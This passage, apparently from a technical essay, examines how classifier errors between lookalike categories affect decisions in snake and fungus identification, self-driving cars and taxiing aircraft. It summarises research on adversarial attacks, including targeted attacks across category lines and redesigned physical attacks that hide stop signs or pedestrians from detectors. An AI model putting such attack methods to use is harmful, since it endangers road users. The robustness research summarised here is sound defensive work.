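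The winning SnakeCLEF team scored 83.6 out of 100 on a measure that combined species identification with the different kinds of confusion, but that score isn't the percentage of snakes it named correctly. *Transfer Learning with Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Snake Identification* (2024) includes a leaderboard where the winner has a combined score of 85.6 but a species accuracy of only 72.0%. Another entry scored 39.7 with an accuracy of zero. Only one eleventh of the combined score depends directly on naming the species correctly.

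Mimics don't fully explain where the winner did badly. Its total penalty was 1,844 in India, 325 in Central America and 358 in southern Africa. Picek and colleagues suggest that the penalty was lower in southern Africa than in India because southern Africa has relatively few mimics. But the test set had 2,395 observations from India and only 462 from southern Africa. If the contest counted every observation, the penalty per observation was about 0.77 in both places and only 0.24 in Central America, where mimicry is more exact than in India. Other differences, such as the number of training pictures of each species, may have mattered more.

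Every team that described its method found that adapting the training to the unequal penalties improved its results, and the systems became more cautious in classifying snakes that might be venomous. The winning team also trained separate parts of its network on venomous and harmless species. Picek and colleagues took the success of such designs as a sign that venomous snakes have recognisable visual features. If so, a camera can capture some of the difference between venomous and harmless snakes, though an exact mimic may have no distinguishing feature.

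### Poisonous and edible fungi

The best FungiCLEF team on the poison measure had an average penalty of 0.072 per observation, compared with 0.651 for the organisers' simple baseline. Over 10,000 mushrooms, that is a total penalty of 720, which could mean about seven poisonous mushrooms labelled edible, 720 edible ones labelled poisonous, or a mixture. Someone who plans to eat the mushrooms would want the two counts separately.

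Calling every mushroom poisonous would incur a penalty of at most 1 per observation, because the only errors would be edible mushrooms called poisonous, which carry the smaller penalty. One team's classifier averaged 1.604, which is worse than calling every mushroom poisonous. That team had technical trouble with its submission and did better after the contest ended.

A classifier that names species more accurately isn't necessarily safer. The team with the lowest poison cost got at least 37.7% of species wrong in its official entries. Another team got as few as 26.9% wrong, but its lowest poison cost was 0.396, more than five times the first team's. The overall winner had a low poison cost of 0.081 because its system avoided naming an edible species when there was a significant chance that the mushroom was poisonous.

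The 2025 contest dropped the penalties for confusing poisonous and edible species and focused on rare species with at most four training observations each. The winner's five best guesses included the right species 78.9% of the time (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025, *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025*). A shortlist can help an expert, but it doesn't settle whether to eat a mushroom if only some of the five species are edible. ImageCLEF's listed 2026 programme has no contest for snakes or fungi, so these scores may not reflect what newer models can do.

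A classifier with high average accuracy can still do badly on lookalikes, as it can on rare groups, so a tester should measure accuracy on lookalikes separately. *CrypticBio* (2025), a collection of pictures of species that people commonly confuse, makes this possible for fungi, plants and several groups of animals.

### Ten thousand bags and a hundred rocks

How a designer should handle lookalikes depends on how common each one is and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 10,000 bags and 100 rocks in the road, and its classifier mistakes 10% of each for the other. If the cars brake only for objects labelled "rock", they hit 10 rocks and brake needlessly for 1,000 bags. If they brake for every object, they hit no rocks but brake needlessly for all 10,000 bags.

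To compare these choices, let one needless stop cost 1. The table shows the total cost if hitting a rock is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, and if it is 1,000 times as bad:

| Rule | Rocks hit | Needless stops | Total cost if a rock costs 20 | Total cost if a rock costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Act on the label | 10 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 11,000 |
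| Treat everything as a rock | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Acting on the label is the best of the three rules if hitting a rock is between about 11 and 900 times as bad as a needless stop. Below that range the cars should never brake, and above it they should always brake. The ratio depends on the situation. Driving slowly over a fist-sized rock may do little damage, while hitting a large one at motorway speed could kill someone. A needless stop does almost no harm on an empty street but can cause a crash if another car is close behind.

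The classifier is equally accurate for rocks and bags, but its label "rock" is usually wrong because bags are so much more common. It gives that label to 90 rocks and 1,000 bags, so about 11 in 12 objects labeled "rock" are bags. The label "bag" is wrong only about once in 900 times.

The same arithmetic applies to a drone that has to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, which can be hard when both groups include similar trucks. If 1 in 101 vehicles were military and the classifier confused 10% of each kind, about 11 in every 12 vehicles it labelled "military" would be civilian. Readers could not tell this from a published accuracy of 90%. They would also need the error rate for each kind of vehicle and an estimate of how common each kind is where the drone will fly.

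### Redrawing the categories

A designer can sometimes replace a distinction that the classifier can't make with one that the sensors can measure. The car could separate low objects from tall ones, instead of bags from rocks, and drive over anything less than 10 centimetres high. Suppose 8,000 of the bags and 30 of the rocks are that low, and the car can clear them safely. It would then brake for the other 2,000 bags and 70 rocks, and hit nothing.

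The car could still misjudge an object close to the new boundary, but that mistake is likely to be milder. Rocks 9 and 11 centimetres high pose similar risks, unlike a bag and a rock of the same size.

The objection is that the new boundary has to match the danger. A low rock might be safe between the wheels but dangerous under one of them. Waymo's utility pole recall also shows that a measure of harm used in place of a name can be wrong. Sometimes the difference that matters has no easily visible sign. Speed limits of 35 and 85 require different speeds however the signs are grouped, and a snake's size doesn't show whether it is venomous.

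A designer could put a coral snake and its mimic in one category, "possible coral snake", so that confusing them no longer changes the action. This works only because both snakes then get the same response, which the designer still has to choose.

### Taking the cautious action for both

The usual choice is the action that would be safe if the more dangerous possibility were true. Braking for everything avoids all 100 rocks, and refusing every doubtful mushroom prevents poisoning. The objection is that this causes many false alarms, which Uber had tried to avoid by delaying emergency braking in its Tempe test car.

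It isn't always clear which action is cautious. Waymo's cars may have entered construction zones partly because they were avoiding other hazards. A stopped car may be protecting children crossing to a school bus, or it may be blocking an ambulance. Giving antivenom to everyone with a possible venomous bite is cautious only if the antivenom doesn't harm people who don't need it.

A milder action can reduce the drawbacks of caution. Slowing down for every bag disrupts traffic less than stopping and gives the car more time to identify the object. Waymo chose this approach for possible construction zones. But slowing down was not enough on the flooded road, so a designer has to check that the milder action is acceptable if the worst possibility is true.

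### Adding a sensor

A second sensor may distinguish things that look the same on camera. Suppose it also mistakes 10% of bags for rocks and 10% of rocks for bags, but its errors are independent of the camera's.

If the cars brake when either sensor indicates a rock, they hit 1 rock and brake needlessly for 1,900 bags. The total harm equals 1,920 needless stops if hitting a rock is as bad as 20 of them, and 2,900 if it is as bad as 1,000. If the cars brake only when both sensors indicate a rock, they hit 19 rocks but brake for only 100 bags. The total harm is then 480 needless stops if hitting a rock is as bad as 20, and 19,100 if it is as bad as 1,000. The second sensor helps in both cases, but the designer still has to decide how to combine the two readings.

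However, the second sensor's errors may not be independent of the camera's. Heavy rain could affect both, and a bag full of rubble might fool both. If the second sensor made exactly the same mistakes as the camera, it would add nothing. The best test for a particular pair of lookalikes may also be impractical. Janouskova and colleagues note that many fungi can be told apart reliably only by analysing their DNA or examining their spores under a microscope, which someone collecting mushrooms in a forest is unlikely to do.

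Knowing the location can serve the same purpose as a sensor. Only about 125 of the world's roughly 4,000 snake species live in any one place, according to Picek and colleagues, so knowing where someone took a photograph rules out most of the alternatives. This helps distinguish similar snakes from different continents, but not a mimic from the venomous snake it lives alongside. A map can give a car the speed limit or the edge of the road, but it won't show a rock that fell an hour ago.

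### Asking a person

A car could stop and send a picture to a person when it can't identify an object. If the fleet did this for everything labelled "rock", people would answer 1,090 questions. If every answer were correct, the cars wouldn't wait longer than necessary behind the 1,000 bags in that group, but they would still hit the 10 rocks labelled "bag", because they wouldn't ask about those. Asking about all 10,100 objects would prevent this, but the cars would have to slow down or stop for each one while they waited.

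Asking a person only when the classifier is uncertain would be more efficient, provided that its uncertainty reliably signals error. The person can also make the same mistake as the classifier. Coral snake mimics fool both, so an untrained person looking at the same photograph may not help much.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, encountered a school bus picking up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit. The car had already taken the cautious action by stopping, and it would have been right to keep waiting.

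## Attackers who aim at the line between categories

In the earlier example of a car following other vehicles, wrong labels changed the car's action in 2% of cases. That calculation assumes errors arise by chance. An attacker who alters an image can ignore the harmless errors and look for one that changes the action. A rare error is then as useful to the attacker as a common one, if a small enough alteration can produce it.

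### The smallest change that matters

In *On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers*, Alkhouri, Bak and colleagues define two distances that measure how hard a classifier is to fool. Let h(x) be the fine label the classifier gives picture x, and let η be a change to the picture, of size ‖η‖. As before, c maps each label to its category.

- The fine distance is the smallest ‖η‖ for which h(x + η) ≠ h(x), so that the label changes.
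- The category distance is the smallest ‖η‖ for which c(h(x + η)) ≠ c(h(x)), so that the category changes.

Changing the category always changes the label, so the category distance can't be smaller than the fine distance, but it may not be much larger. Suppose the classifier labels a picture of a van "car" after a change of size 0.20 and "road sign" after a change of size 0.50. If no other label is closer, the fine distance is 0.20 and the category distance is 0.50. If "road sign" needed a change of only 0.21, grouping vans with cars would give almost no protection. For a category with a single label, such as "pedestrian" in the sidewalk example, the two distances are equal.

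This relation holds only if the system takes the category from the top label. Suppose it instead adds up the probabilities of the labels in each category, and the shape at the roadside gets 0.48 for "pole", 0.30 for "pedestrian" and 0.22 for "cyclist". The system chooses "person", because "pedestrian" and "cyclist" add up to 0.52. An attacker who shifts 0.03 from "pedestrian" to "pole" changes the category, although the top label is "pole" both before and after the attack.

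Alkhouri and colleagues measured both distances on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of clothing pictures. They also trained networks with extra outputs for the categories:

| Pictures and grouping | Training | Average fine distance | Average category distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: animals, cars with trucks, airplanes with ships | Ordinary | 0.149 | 0.216 |
| The same | With category outputs | 0.192 | 0.396 |
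| Clothing: four arbitrary groups | Ordinary | 0.399 | 0.421 |
| The same | With category outputs | 0.390 | 0.443 |
| Clothing: three groups, one for all footwear | Ordinary | 0.399 | 0.588 |
| The same | With category outputs | 0.385 | 1.369 |

With ordinary training, the arbitrary clothing groups made the attacker's task only about 5% harder, while the more natural ones made it 47% harder. The largest distance in the table, 1.369, is that large partly because Alkhouri and colleagues count an attack on a network with category outputs as successful only if it fools both the fine and category outputs. A decision module that reads only one of them would be easier to fool. The figures are also averages, so some pictures may have a category distance barely above their fine distance.

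### Aiming outside the category

Ma and colleagues used a standard attack called projected gradient descent, which alters a picture in small steps. At each step, the attacker calculates which way to shift each colour value to make the correct label less likely, shifts it slightly that way, and undoes any part of the total change that exceeds the limit. The attacker accepts any wrong label, and the one that results tends to be close to the correct label, which is why most of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 stayed in the correct category.

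They then changed the goal, so that each step made one chosen wrong label more likely. They tried every label outside the correct category in turn until one worked. For a ship, that means six animal labels, and for a picture from CIFAR-100, 95 labels. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 pictures kept the right category when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255:

| Network | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attack aimed outside the category |
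|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 98.9% | 79.7% | 0% |
| One network, adversarial training | 97.5% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| One network, TRADES | 95.7% | 88.2% | 79.8% |
| Separate networks, adversarial training | 95.6% | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Separate networks, TRADES | 94.5% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training means training a network on altered pictures. TRADES, a related method, penalizes the network when altering a picture changes its output.

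Against the first network, the aimed attack moved every picture into the wrong category. A tester who tried only the ordinary attack would conclude that grouping protects four pictures in five. Testing with attacks can only set an upper limit on a network's robustness, as Ma and colleagues point out, because a better attack might always exist, and the lowest score is therefore the most informative.

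Testing with the ordinary attack can even make the less robust of two networks look more robust. Ma and colleagues trained a smaller network with an added penalty for putting probability outside the correct category. Under the ordinary attack, it kept the right category for 87.4% of pictures, compared with 84.1% for a network trained without the penalty. Under the aimed attack, it kept the right category for 22.3%, compared with 77.4% for the network without the penalty.

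### Separate networks for categories and labels

The last two rows of the table describe a design that splits the classifier into parts. One network chooses between the categories, and each category has its own network for choosing among its labels. The system multiplies the two results:

probability of a label = probability of its category × probability of the label within that category

Ma and colleagues trained each part separately to resist attacks. Against the attack aimed at the line between categories, their design raised the share of CIFAR-10 pictures kept in the right category by 7.5 percentage points with adversarial training and by 1.5 points with TRADES. On a subset of CIFAR-100 with 25 labels in five categories, the gains were more than 10 points.

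On the full CIFAR-100, the gains against the strongest attack were only 0.4 and 0.1 percentage points. Ma and colleagues ran that attack on 1,000 pictures, so the gains amount to four pictures and one picture. The 21 separate networks also had about four times as many parameters in total as the single network they replaced. With adversarial training, they named 48.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 58.6% for the single network.

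Multiplying the results also gives the attacker another way to cause an error. Suppose the category network gives a picture of a ship 0.55 for "vehicle" and 0.45 for "animal". The vehicle network gives its top label, "ship", only 0.40. The animal network, which was trained only on pictures of animals and has no output for "none of these", gives "cat" 0.90. The products are 0.22 for "ship" and about 0.41 for "cat", so the top label is "cat" even though the category network was right.

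This may be why attacking the whole system worked better than attacking the category network alone. With adversarial training on CIFAR-100, 25.8% of pictures survived a 20-step attack on the whole system, compared with 30.0% for an attack on the category network. A decision module that needs only the category could take it directly from the category network, which would prevent this kind of attack.

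### Defending only against the errors that cost something

In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) proposed training a classifier to resist harmful errors more than harmless ones. Their method starts with a cost matrix, a table of the harm done by each possible error. If mistaking a ship for an airplane does no harm, the designer enters zero, and training ignores attacks that cause that error.

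The method also provides a certificate, a proof that no attack within a given limit can succeed on a particular picture. It calculates a region that contains every set of scores the network could produce after any permitted change. The region is larger than necessary because finding the exact one would take too long. If the correct label outscores every seriously wrong label throughout the region, no permitted change to the picture can cause a serious error.

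On handwritten digits, a network trained to resist all errors equally left 10.1% of the 4s without a certificate against being misclassified as 9s. Training against that error alone reduced that share to 1.0%. The improvement was smaller when more errors mattered. For example, when any error on an odd digit counted, the uncertified share fell from 14.5% to 10.0%.

Zhang and Evans also considered a cheque forger who wants to make digits larger. They set the cost of each increase to the square of the difference between the digits, so turning a 1 into a 7 costs 36 and turning a 7 into an 8 costs 1. Decreases cost nothing. The average cost of the errors that the method couldn't rule out fell from 2.25 to 0.95, and the error rate on unaltered digits hardly changed. A bank would need different costs, because a digit's position usually matters more than its size. Changing the first digit of $1,200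 to a 2 adds $1,000 but would cost 1 under this scheme, while changing the last digit to a 9 adds $9 and would cost 81.

On CIFAR-10, when the only errors that counted were animals labelled as vehicles, the share of animal pictures without a certificate fell from 16.7% to 7.4%. But the attacker could change each colour value by only 2 steps out of 255, and the network mislabelled more than a quarter of the unaltered pictures. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that their method works only for small networks and simple attacks.

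### Certificates from random noise

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) produced certificates of this kind for larger networks. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. A small alteration to the original can change the vote shares only slightly, because the noisy copies of the altered picture look much like those of the original. The vote shares therefore limit what an attacker can achieve.

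If p_A is the share of votes for the winning label and p_B the share for the runner-up, no change smaller than this radius can alter the label:

radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.05 becomes −1.64. Xin and colleagues guard only against harmful errors by replacing the runner-up with the most common harmful label.

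Suppose σ is 0.5 and the votes for a picture of a van are 60% "van", 30% "car", 5% "bus" and 5% "pedestrian". The ordinary radius is 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.52), or about 0.19. If only "pedestrian" would be a harmful answer, the radius is 0.25 × (0.25 + 1.64), or about 0.47. An attacker's change of size 0.3 might therefore switch the answer to "car" but can't switch it to "pedestrian".

Xin and colleagues proved that the radius for harmful errors is never smaller than the ordinary one, just as the category distance is never smaller than the fine distance. The two radii are equal when choosing the runner-up class would be a harmful error. In practice, the system estimates the vote shares from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

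They also trained networks to enlarge the radius where it mattered most. When they protected one CIFAR-10 label against every error, they could certify 54.8% of its pictures against changes of size 0.5, compared with 27.3% for the best method that treated all labels equally. When only one particular wrong label mattered, they could certify 92.4%, compared with 58.0%. Giving the important pictures more weight in an existing training method reached 53.5% in the first case and 80.4% in the second, so the new training method accounts for only part of the gain.

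A change of size 0.5 is small. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, each value changes by about 2 steps out of 255.

A certificate also doesn't make a classifier accurate. On photographs of skin lesions, Xin and colleagues weighted a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Even with no attacker, their classifier recognized only 41.3% of malignant lesions, compared with at most 25% for the other smoothing methods they tested.

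### Attacking a classifier that weighs costs

A classifier can also account for costs after training by choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost, as in the rule for braking at a 1% chance of a person. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) attacked a classifier of this kind on ImageNet. They randomly chose 100 of the 1,000 labels as "sensitive". They assigned a cost of 200 to mistaking a sensitive object for an ordinary one, and 5 to the opposite mistake. Confusing two sensitive labels had a cost of 2, and confusing two ordinary ones had a cost of 1.

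They tried attacks aimed at a costly wrong label, and also designed an attack on the expected cost itself. It alters the picture to make even the cheapest answer as costly as possible, which pushes the classifier towards a state of doubt where no answer is safe. The average costs per picture were:

| How the classifier chooses | No attack | Aimed at a costly label | Aimed at the expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
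| Most likely label | 6.47 | 8.45 | 13.94 |
| Lowest expected cost | 2.38 | 2.98 | 3.50 |

Weighing costs helped, even though the attackers knew the network and the cost matrix. But a cautious classifier makes more errors overall. Without an attack, the classifier that weighed costs had an accuracy of 61.2%, compared with 68.3% for the one that chose the most likely label. The attack on expected cost reduced the 61.2% to 49.2%. Giving every picture the same sensitive label would have an average cost of about 4.7, not much more than 3.50.

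The result also depends on calibration. When the attackers corrected the probabilities they used to plan the attack but the defender did not correct its own, the average cost rose to 4.16. It was 3.39 when both sides corrected theirs.

### Robustness that does not carry over to broader classes

In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested versions of CLIP, a vision-language model, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks on specific classes, such as "horse" and "zebra". These versions resisted poorly when the attacks targeted classes one level up, such as "equine". Pictures altered to confuse the broader classes also often led to wrong answers about the specific ones.

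This is consistent with the rule that changing the category is at least as hard as changing the label, because the rule applies only to a system that finds the specific class first and then looks up its category. CLIP can match a picture to "equine" in a separate comparison from matching it to "horse". A designer who uses a model like CLIP this way should test the exact procedure that produces the category.

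Dong and colleagues instead trained CLIP against attacks at several levels of the class hierarchy at once. Across 15 image datasets, the model's accuracy on specific classes under attack averaged 44.3%, compared with 37.9% to 43.9% for four earlier methods. In these tests, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 1 step out of 255. When the attacker could change it by up to 4 steps, accuracy fell to 9.9%.

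### From a fooled detector to a missed stop

These experiments all measured responses to single pictures, but a car sees a sign many times as it approaches. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector would make a car fail to stop. They printed the altered signs, filmed them outdoors from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found them. They then used those detection rates to simulate a car travelling at 25 to 35 mph.

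The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71% across the distances tested, but the car stopped correctly in every run with every attack.

The 71% is misleading because that detector couldn't find even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. By the same calculation, an unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of about 66%.

The car's tracker also protected it. A tracker links detections over time. With the settings from the Apollo driving software, it starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. In one test, the detector still found the altered sign in 90% of images at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 mph would have to brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of six in a row would be about one in a million.

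Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to hide the stop sign at distances where the car could otherwise detect it and still have room to stop. These attacks made the car run the sign in about 70% of simulated runs on average, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the detector and the speed. The original attacks had failed because their designers had optimized them for the wrong distances, and a tracker alone could not defeat the redesigned ones.

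Pedestrians had less protection. An existing attack uses a T-shirt printed with a pattern that hides its wearer from the detector. It led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned version did so in 82%. These attacks bypass the categories because they make the detector miss an object rather than misclassify it.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published hiding attacks on four commercial cars from 2023 and 2024. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. The attacks succeeded every time in two combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign reader, and never in the other 28.

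The researchers suspected that the cars' memory partly explained the failures. They showed each car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, covered it for up to a minute, then drove past. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If it works with probability x at each of m independent moments, it succeeds overall with probability xᵐ. An attack that fakes a sign has to work only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding a sign works about 3% of the time and faking one works about 97% of the time.

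Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that the attacks fooled had it. The tests also took place at 5 mph in sunshine. The researchers judged success by whether the sign appeared on the car's display, so the tests don't show how the cars would have driven.

Whether memory helps against a wrong label depends on how the car uses it. Suppose a car takes a majority vote over five independent readings of a speed limit. If an attack changes each reading with probability 0.3, the vote is wrong about 16% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, the vote is wrong about 68% of the time, which is worse than a single reading.

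Readings of an altered sign are also far from independent, because the same alteration appears in every image. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to its internal workings. A car that misreads 35 as 85 in every image, as the Tesla did with the taped sign, will store the wrong limit.

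## Measuring the effect of label errors on a whole system

Two cars can mislabel the same share of images and behave very differently, because one discards a wrong label after a moment and the other keeps it. To find out whether a system's decisions are insulated from such errors, an engineer has to trace the errors over time and through the planner to the car's behavior.

### From one image to a whole approach

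In the earlier example, wrong labels changed a following car's action in 2% of cases. If the car classifies an object in 20 images while approaching it, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong action is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

Errors in consecutive images are seldom independent, because the images are so similar. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a car's perception is safe, treats errors in an object's position as independent when rain causes them, but not when a reflective surface on an oncoming car keeps causing the same error. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) found that, in recorded drives, one system reported a nonexistent object for 19 seconds and another missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds.

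Whether this makes the 33% too high or too low depends on how many wrong images are needed to cause harm. Suppose the classifier gets 2% of objects wrong in all 20 images and never errs on the rest. If a single wrong image is enough, only 2% of approaches go wrong. But if harm takes six wrong images in a row, as with a tracker that drops an object after six misses, independent errors would almost never cause it, because the chance that any particular six images are all wrong is about 6 in 100 billion. The persistent errors would still cause harm in 2% of approaches.

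*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar effect in simulations of a car following another vehicle. Raising the rate at which the car detected the other vehicle prevented collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

How long false detections last can also reverse a comparison between two systems. In Kaul and colleagues' tests on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, AB3DMOT reported 36,239 cars that weren't there and CenterPoint reported 40,172. But AB3DMOT's false cars lasted longer. When the researchers added up the speed a vehicle would lose by braking for each false car, AB3DMOT's total was about 50% higher.

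### Counting what the planner needs to know

In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray return to the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian and otherwise drive on, and calculate how likely it is to stop when it should.

The method first builds the confusion matrix from the statements the planner uses, such as "there is a pedestrian", instead of from object classes. That statement is enough for a planner that stops for one pedestrian just as it does for five. Two statements, one about pedestrians and one about obstacles, give four possible descriptions of a scene. Each further statement doubles the number, so separate statements for all 23 kinds of object in nuScenes would give more than 8 million. The method therefore suits planners that make few distinctions.

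They then make a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance, because a detector's performance changes with distance.

The last step turns the matrices into a Markov chain. This is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. The probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it. Here a state consists of the car's position and speed, together with what is really at the crosswalk. For each state, the method goes through every possible output of the detector and looks up what the car would do:

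probability of a move = sum of the probabilities of all outputs that cause that move

The calculation adds together outputs that cause the same move, so within-category errors, which confuse one of these outputs with another, have no effect on the result.

In the invented confusion matrix for the sidewalk car, the classifier labelled a pedestrian "pedestrian" 92% of the time, "other object" 6% and "empty" 2%. Suppose the car is moving at speed 2, and each "pedestrian" output reduces its speed by 1 until it stops. The other two outputs leave the speed unchanged, so the car has an 8% chance of not slowing at each step. With two looks, both outputs must be correct for the car to stop, which happens 0.92² ≈ 85% of the time. With three looks, it needs only two correct outputs and stops about 98% of the time. A program called a model checker does the same calculation for chains with far more states.

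The chain draws a new error at every step, so it leaves out errors that persist from one step to the next. In the example, if the classifier gave the same answer throughout each approach, the car would stop 92% of the time with either two looks or three.

### Testing the method on recorded drives

Badithela and colleagues tested YOLOv3, an older detector, on the front-camera images from 85 nuScenes scenes. These are the results for pedestrians within 10 metres:

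| Way of counting | Total | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pedestrian separately | 152 | 31 | 20% |
| Each image that contains a pedestrian | 101 | 27 | 27% |

The second row is less pessimistic because the two methods count groups differently. If five people are waiting together and the detector finds one, the car would stop, but the first method counts one success and four misses, while the second counts a single success.

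Even at the model's lowest top speed, the calculated chance that the car would meet all its requirements was only about 20%. Counting by statements gave higher probabilities than counting by object, and splitting the matrix by distance roughly doubled the probability at low speeds. The researchers attribute the low probabilities partly to using a single camera, no tracking and a detector trained on different images. When they tried invented matrices in which the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians, the car nearly always met its requirements.

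However, this test provides almost no evidence about mislabelled objects, because all 786 errors within 10 metres, counted object by object, were misses. The detector never labelled a pedestrian as an obstacle or an obstacle as a pedestrian, so regrouping the labels could not have prevented those errors. The table of results also has no false alarms, because the researchers ignored detections that matched no annotated object.

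False alarms matter in this example because the car must not stop when nobody is there. Badithela and colleagues warned in 2021 that tuning a classifier to find as many pedestrians as possible isn't always the best way to meet a system's requirements.

A less pessimistic estimate may be too optimistic. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that verification based on a confusion matrix split by distance can wrongly pass an unsafe system.

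The probabilities come from limited data. With 27 detections in 101 images, the detection probability could be anywhere from roughly 19% to 36% due to chance alone, even if the images are independent.

A detector's performance can also change within a distance band. Suppose it finds 90% of pedestrians at 10 metres but only 50% at 20 metres. An average of 70% for the whole band would overstate the detector's performance for a fast car that has to start braking at 20 metres.

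Cleaveland and colleagues replace each single probability with a range wide enough to allow for both problems, then calculate the worst result within those ranges. They tested this on an automatic braking system in a driving simulator with a newer detector, YOLO11. Their estimates were conservative, unlike those from simpler methods. But the detector only had to report whether an obstacle was there, so this test didn't involve wrong names either.

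### An airplane on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied a similar calculation to an experimental Boeing system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The researchers sorted these estimates into five positions and three headings. They had 11,108 test images, with these results for heading:

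| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The system is partly insulated from label errors. In the researchers' model, the controller has only three actions (steer left, steer right or go straight), and it takes the same one for "slightly left of the line" and "far left". TaxiNet labelled only 25% of the "far left" images correctly, but it gave 62% of them one of the two left labels.

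Over all the images, though, this grouping helps very little. TaxiNet got the position wrong in 4,178 images, and the wrong label belonged to the right group in only 418 (10%) of them. The other 90% of the errors could change the steering, depending on the heading.

Some errors do harm at once. Suppose the plane is on the centre line and pointing right, but TaxiNet classifies its heading as left. The controller steers further right, and in the model the plane immediately turns past its 35-degree limit.

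The plane leaves the taxiway if it strays more than 8 metres from the centre line. In the published model, a plane that starts on the line and pointing straight ahead has about a 21% chance of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps. This isn't an estimate for a real airplane, because the model simplifies both the plane's movement and its controller.

The researchers then added a run-time check, a set of rules for detecting patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops trying after ten failures in a row. About 18% of the test images failed. On the rest, accuracy was only slightly higher, at 76% instead of 70% for heading and 66% instead of 62% for position. But the chance of leaving the taxiway fell by a third, to about 14%. Small changes in accuracy can have a larger effect on the whole system because each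 error affects the plane's next position.

The benefit depends on the second image being better than the first. The model assumes that each new image has the same 18% chance of failing, so ten failures in a row would happen in only about one step in 30 million. If low sun spoiled the first image, it would probably spoil the next one too, and the system would give up much more often.

### When the light changes

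Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the taxiway images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the chance that the plane would stray too far from the centre line during 40 steps. These are the worst results for a plane that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead:

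| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Chance of straying too far |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

The last row uses one confusion matrix for all the images, as the earlier study did. This amounts to assuming that the light changes at random from one step to the next. The result is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

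An engineer may not know in advance how the light will change. But if the chance of an error in any one period is at most ε in any light, the chance of at least one error over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This formula has the same form as the one for 20 images, but it doesn't assume that the periods are independent. The engineer has to prove that the limit ε holds for every position the plane might be in at the end of the previous period.

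Watson and colleagues also modelled a small race car that used lidar. Its worst-case chance of failure was 6.9% over four right-hand turns and 33.8% over four left-hand turns. Someone choosing which direction the car should drive around a track would not see this difference in an average over both kinds of turn.

### Acting correctly under the wrong name

A more direct way to look for insulation is to record both whether a system named an object correctly and whether it then acted correctly. In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with seven vision-language models of 3 to 11 billion parameters.

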